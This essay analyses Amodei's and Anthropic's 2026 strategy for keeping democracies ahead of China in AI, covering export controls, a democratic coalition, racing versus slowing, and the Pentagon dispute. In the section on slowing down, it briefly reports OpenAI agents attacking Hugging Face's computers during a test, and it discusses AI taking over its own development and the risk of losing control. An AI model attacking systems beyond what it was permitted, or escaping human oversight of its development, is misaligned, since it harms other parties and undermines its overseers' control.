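Critics say the controls help China become self-sufficient, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which can then spend more on developing better chips. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, told Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began and still can't make enough.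 It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Beijing's behaviour this year weakens Huang's argument, since American chip sales can't keep China dependent if its government won't let them in. But it also suggests that chips are a weaker bargaining tool than they look. Chinese AI companies badly want the chips, and Anthropic quotes an executive at one who called the effect of supplying them "huge, really huge". Yet their government seems willing to make them wait while it builds its own industry.

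The case for withholding chipmaking machines from China is stronger than the case for withholding chips. Without the machines, Chinese factories find it harder to produce substitutes for foreign chips, whereas a ban on chips gives those factories more customers. Both kinds of leverage will end once China can make enough good chips of its own, and nobody knows when that will be.

### How far ahead are the democracies?

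Chinese models are months behind American ones. In January 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that they had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch had earlier estimated that open models, which anyone can download, lagged by about three months on average. These models come from various countries, but many of the best are Chinese. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the United States led China by "at least several months". It wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

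These estimates compare when models reached similar test scores. Chinese models may look closer to American ones than they are if their developers trained them to do well on the tests, and American companies may have better models that they haven't released. Test scores also don't show how many copies of a model each country can run, which depends on chips.

An advantage in chips amounts roughly to a lead in time. If America has *R* times as much computing power as China, and each country's computing power grows by a factor of *g* a year, China reaches America's present level after ln(*R*) / ln(*g*) years. Epoch has found that the computing power used to train the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year.

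| American advantage in computing power | Lead if computing power grows 4.5-fold a year | Lead if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | 7 months | 15 months |
| 11-fold | 19 months | 42 months |
| 25-fold | 26 months | 56 months |

Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry, which fits its target of a 12-to-24-month lead. The 25-fold row assumes that all of China's computing power comes from Huawei and all of America's from Nvidia, with Huawei's total at 4% of Nvidia's.

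The actual lead is about seven months, which an advantage of only 2.4-fold would produce. Chinese companies must therefore be getting far more computing power than Chinese factories supply, or using it more efficiently. Anthropic blames smuggling, rented chips and distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. In one smuggling case, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. But Anthropic also says Chinese companies have world-class engineers. If their skill explains most of the difference, closing the loopholes will gain less time than the table suggests.

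A seven-month lead is short compared with most negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972, to agree on their first limits on nuclear missiles. During talks that long, China would gain every ability America had at the start, with nearly two years of talks left. Beijing could wait out a threat based on any one of those abilities, as Stalin waited out the American nuclear monopoly. To keep up the pressure, the United States would need a steady supply of new advantages that mattered, or a growing lead.

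A short lead is more useful for defence than for coercion. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding flaws in software. That month the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025. An attacker who got a similar model seven months later would have fewer flaws to exploit. So a lead of months can make democracies harder to attack, and may attract partners, but democracies probably can't use it to force China to accept terms it dislikes.

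### A coalition and its members

The entente strategy, which Amodei proposed in 2024, relies on the fact that no single country controls the supply chain for AI chips. If the Netherlands or Japan sold China the chipmaking machines that America withheld, American export controls would mostly hurt American companies. A coalition could coordinate controls across the supply chain. It could also require companies and countries to meet its standards before trading in its members' combined market.

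In the June 2026 version, Amodei wants coalition members to share chips and chipmaking machines freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would also defend each other with AI, coordinate their safety rules and approve new medicines together. Each country that joined would make membership more valuable to the next and increase the disadvantage of staying out.

Nothing quite like this exists. The closest thing is Pax Silica, which the State Department started in December 2025 to coordinate the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI requires. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain, Singapore and India, but also Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies. A coalition that needs money, energy and data centres will be tempted to admit countries that have them, regardless of how their governments treat critics.

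American policy also makes it harder to share chips. The November rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the chips might end up in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for companies with headquarters in the United States. An American company can send chips to its own data centre in Brazil without a licence if it reports the shipment, while a Brazilian competitor needs permission. Brazil and Indonesia have already joined China's new AI organisation. Democracies will need to persuade countries like these, and the rule gives those countries another reason to distrust an American-led coalition.

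Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a closed group will struggle to verify compliance and to be seen as legitimate. A biological weapon designed with AI could kill people in every country, so rules against it have to cover countries outside the coalition. Amodei could answer that a small group can agree on good rules sooner and then admit others. That is plausible for medicine and product safety, but less so for inspections, because China is unlikely to let in inspectors from a coalition whose purpose is to outcompete it.

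*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country arms itself because another's defensive measures look aggressive. The coalition he describes would produce large numbers of AI-powered drones and pool its members' intelligence. Chinese planners could not easily tell whether it was meant for defence.

### Access on conditions

Amodei proposed offering other countries the benefits of AI in exchange for their support, and compared this to Atoms for Peace. Under that programme, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. The programme helped create the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors still check nuclear sites. But Canada supplied India with a reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. The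 suppliers had little control over the reactor once it was running, and India used it to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974.

AI that customers use over the internet gives the supplier more control, because it can cut off a customer who breaks the conditions. Customers know this, especially since an American order in June shut off Anthropic's best models. A careful government would want a second supplier, and Chinese companies offer free models.

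Few suppliers now attach conditions about repression to their sales. None of the reported conditions for H200 sales concerned how the Chinese government treats its people. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies, according to Chhabra. This may keep its models from people who would misuse them, but it gives nobody in China a reason to behave differently, because Anthropic would refuse them either way.

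Amodei's strategy has a central conflict between using chips to bargain with China and withholding them to stay ahead. Chips can work as a bargaining tool only if China would get them in return for doing something. If the United States withholds them to stay ahead, handing them over would defeat that purpose, even if China did what it asked. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". China would benefit from a safer world but wouldn't get the chips, which are what it most obviously wants.

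The United States has tried before to make China's access to its market depend on human rights. In May 1993, President Clinton announced that China would keep its normal trading terms only if it made progress. A year later China had made little progress, and American companies were lobbying hard to keep the trade. Clinton renewed the terms and dropped the condition. Beijing could see that carrying out the threat would hurt American businesses as well as China.

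A ruler may also have more to lose by accepting the conditions than by refusing them. Suppose AI surveillance cuts a regime's yearly risk of falling from 4% to 2%. If those risks stay constant, the regime can expect to last another 50 years with the surveillance and 25 without it. Better medicine and faster growth may not persuade a ruler to give up half his regime's expected life. A government that faces real elections and doesn't rely on mass surveillance gives up much less by promising not to use it. Conditional offers are therefore most likely to work in countries that haven't yet built such systems, and least likely in China.

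### A taboo on AI-enabled repression

Amodei wants democracies to ban the worst uses of AI at home and then use that precedent to build an international taboo. He considers mass domestic surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He finds autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder to judge, because democracies might need them for defence. He suggests that large-scale surveillance and propaganda, and some attacks with autonomous weapons, might count as crimes against humanity.

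International law would need to change to cover all of this. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a crime against humanity must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The treaty lists acts such as murder, torture, unlawful imprisonment and persecution, but not surveillance. The closest listed act is persecution, which means severely depriving people of basic rights because of the group they belong to. The court can prosecute persecution only in connection with another listed act or another crime within its powers.

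A prosecutor might therefore be able to charge officials who used AI to choose people for detention camps, but an official who read everyone's messages and detained nobody would probably be safe from such charges. In 2022, the UN human rights office concluded under existing law that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity.

Governments could propose such a law when UN members negotiate a separate treaty on crimes against humanity, which they plan to do in 2028 and 2029. But many governments would oppose a definition that might cover their own intelligence services, and China and the United States have not joined the International Criminal Court. The Security Council can refer a case from a country outside the court, but China could veto a referral of its own case.

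National courts can sometimes act instead. In 2022, a German court sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer who had moved to Germany, to life in prison for crimes against humanity. A few cases like this wouldn't stop a determined government, but they could worry the engineers and officials who run its surveillance, especially those who hope to travel or work abroad.

Taboos are easier to maintain when people can see someone breaking them. A gas attack leaves victims with recognisable injuries, and most countries have been willing to give up chemical weapons. AI surveillance can be invisible, and every large state wants some of it. The label could also backfire, because a ruler who expects a trial has even less reason to leave office peacefully.

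### The case against seeking a lead

Tegmark's main objection to the entente is that nobody knows how to control AI smarter than people. He calls the competition to build it a "suicide race" rather than an arms race that one side can win, because both sides lose if either builds something it can't control. He thinks the American and Chinese governments would each want to prevent this for their own sake. They could adopt national safety standards, as they do for drugs and aircraft, and keep developing AI tools that people can control.

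Amodei shares some of this fear but argues that careful developers can make the risks very small. He also argues that pausing is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

Whether racing is worthwhile depends on how bad an authoritarian lead in AI would be compared with losing control of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing raises democracies' chance of getting powerful AI first from 50% to 80%, but also raises the chance that someone loses control of it from 10% to 30%. If a democratic lead is worth 100, an authoritarian lead 40 and loss of control 0, racing scores 0.7 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40) = 62 and going carefully scores 63, which is about the same. If an authoritarian lead is as bad as losing control, racing scores 56 and going carefully scores 45. Someone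 who expects an authoritarian lead to bring permanent totalitarian rule will therefore accept much more risk of losing control than someone who expects it to bring another few decades of the Chinese Communist Party.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state close to dominating the world with AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage it. The rivals might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training of its models, attack its power supply or data centres with malware, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They still want the United States to compete, for instance by making more of its own chips, but think a bid for an AI monopoly would be self-defeating.

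Sabotage might not work as reliably as they suggest. A country can spread out its data centres or protect them, and an important advance might be an idea that spies don't notice. It is also unclear how close to dominance one side can come before the other attacks. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer threshold, because everyone can tell when a bomb has gone off. But even if sabotage is unreliable, trying to win the race isn't safe, because a failed attack could still start a war.

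This creates a problem for Anthropic's target. China has so far tolerated a gap of several months. If a two-year lead is large enough to force concessions, it would also give China much more reason to attack. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how large Amodei thinks the lead has to be, and how China would react if America obtained it. Without answers to those questions, we can't conclude that a larger lead would improve America's position.

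### Slowing down while staying ahead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and that democracies coordinate to limit the pace of progress and then seek as much agreement as possible with authoritarian governments. In November he also proposed legal "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own development.

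He thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. But if China continues at its normal speed, each month of American delay shortens the US lead by a month. A year's delay would turn a seven-month US lead into a five-month Chinese lead. A US lead of 12 to 24 months would be just enough to cover a delay of one to two years, leaving none of the lead to bargain with.

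Slowing American AI development would give up less of the lead over China if Chinese companies depend on copying American models. If half of their progress comes from those models, a year's delay would slow them too and might shorten the lead by only about six months. Chip controls would also help preserve the lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei combined his call for a slowdown with demands for chip restrictions and stronger protection against theft and distillation, so that China would not overtake.

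This makes his position more consistent than critics on either side admit. Anthropic had already argued in May that a close race pushes companies to release models without proper testing, so a comfortable lead would make caution easier. But American companies would still compete with each other even if China were out of the race. They could use the extra time from a large lead to try to get further ahead of each other, so the speed limits would have to be law.

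Neither the US nor the Chinese government has welcomed the idea of a slowdown. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Trump responded that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that China's state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to protect American hegemony. From Beijing's position, a slowdown combined with chip controls looks like a request to stay behind.

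Some preparation would be useful whoever is ahead. The think tank IFP recommends that the two governments use their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing very fast progress and to prepare ways to verify that both sides follow them. If an accident later frightened both governments into wanting a limit, they would already have done some of the work on how to verify it.

### Would democracies write better rules?

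Democracies also build AI systems that are easy to abuse. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six of them:

- number-plate cameras from the American company Flock Safety
- British police vans with live facial recognition
- SlimmeCheck, which looked for welfare fraud in Amsterdam
- Lavender, which the Israeli army used to identify targets in Gaza
- the police data platform in Xinjiang
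- Sfera, which recognises faces on the Moscow metro

The researchers followed each system through ten stages, from the first idea to its present use. They looked for features that make repression easier, such as combining police records with unrelated government data, exempting the police from the rules, or relying on safeguards that users can ignore. They expected these features to differ between democracies and autocracies but found no clear pattern.

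Sfera began as a way for passengers to pay fares, but in 2022 the authorities used it to detain 141 people in connection with protests. American police have to give a reason when they search Flock's records, but many enter reasons too vague to audit. The Israeli army said analysts checked Lavender's targets, but investigative reports found that they spent about 20 seconds on each, only confirming that the person was male.

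The study is good evidence that living in a democracy does not guarantee protection from these systems, but it doesn't show that the systems do equal harm everywhere. Sania and colleagues deliberately compared systems of very different sizes, so a pilot programme for welfare claims counts the same as a platform that helped to fill detention camps. They also left the study of effective safeguards to later research. Amodei's claim that democracies would write better rules depends heavily on those safeguards, because the important question is whether anyone can stop a bad system once it exists.

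In the study's one encouraging case, Amsterdam formally scrapped SlimmeCheck after audits found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch. The researchers could not confirm reports that Israel had stopped using Lavender. The other four systems, including the American and British ones, were expanding. Citizens of democracies have courts, journalists and elections to help them remove a harmful system, but these six cases give little reason to assume that they will.

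### What Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed

In February 2026, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label intended for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued. By then, OpenAI had agreed to supply the defence department under a contract that it said contained similar limits.

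The Pentagon said it had no plans to do either of the things Anthropic objected to, and that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may do. The second argument has some merit, since nobody elected Amodei, and he has written that companies may become too powerful to trust with AI.

But the law allows a lot of surveillance. Amodei explains that American agencies can buy personal data that companies have collected and analyse it in bulk. He also thinks the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution, and AI could then work out from the recordings who was loyal. "Any lawful purpose" could therefore include much of what he considers illegitimate.

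The dispute supports both sides of the argument about democracies. A company refused to help with mass surveillance, and a judge protected it from the government, a protection no Chinese company could expect. But the government of the most powerful democracy had tried to punish the company for insisting on limits that the government said it had no wish to break. A government deciding whether to join an American-led coalition would notice both the punishment attempt and the court's protection.

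### Limits at home and credibility abroad

Amodei wants laws that would close the gap on purchased data, ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing, and subject such weapons to oversight by courts and legislatures. Anyone in a legal dispute with the government would also have a right to AI as capable as the government's own. Coalition members would have to adopt similar safeguards.

Laws like these would make the coalition's promises easier to believe. A president can drop a policy when it becomes inconvenient, but breaking a law that courts enforce is harder and more public. The White House accord restricts only companies, so it does much less to convince foreigners that the American government has limited itself. An American diplomat asking Indonesia to give up mass surveillance would have a better argument if the United States had already outlawed its own.

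China worries instead that the United States will use AI against it, and a ban on spying on Americans does nothing to ease that worry. Amodei's proposals leave the possibility open. He wants democracies to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries, and he supports using it to weaken autocracies from within. Limits on military AI, or on the pace of development, would matter more to Chinese leaders if someone they trust could verify compliance. Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators inside the company, which could help inspectors learn what to look for, but China is unlikely to trust inspectors chosen by an American company.

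A limit that one country adopts alone can lead to a wider agreement. In November 1969, President Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that banned them. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme and kept it going for about twenty years.
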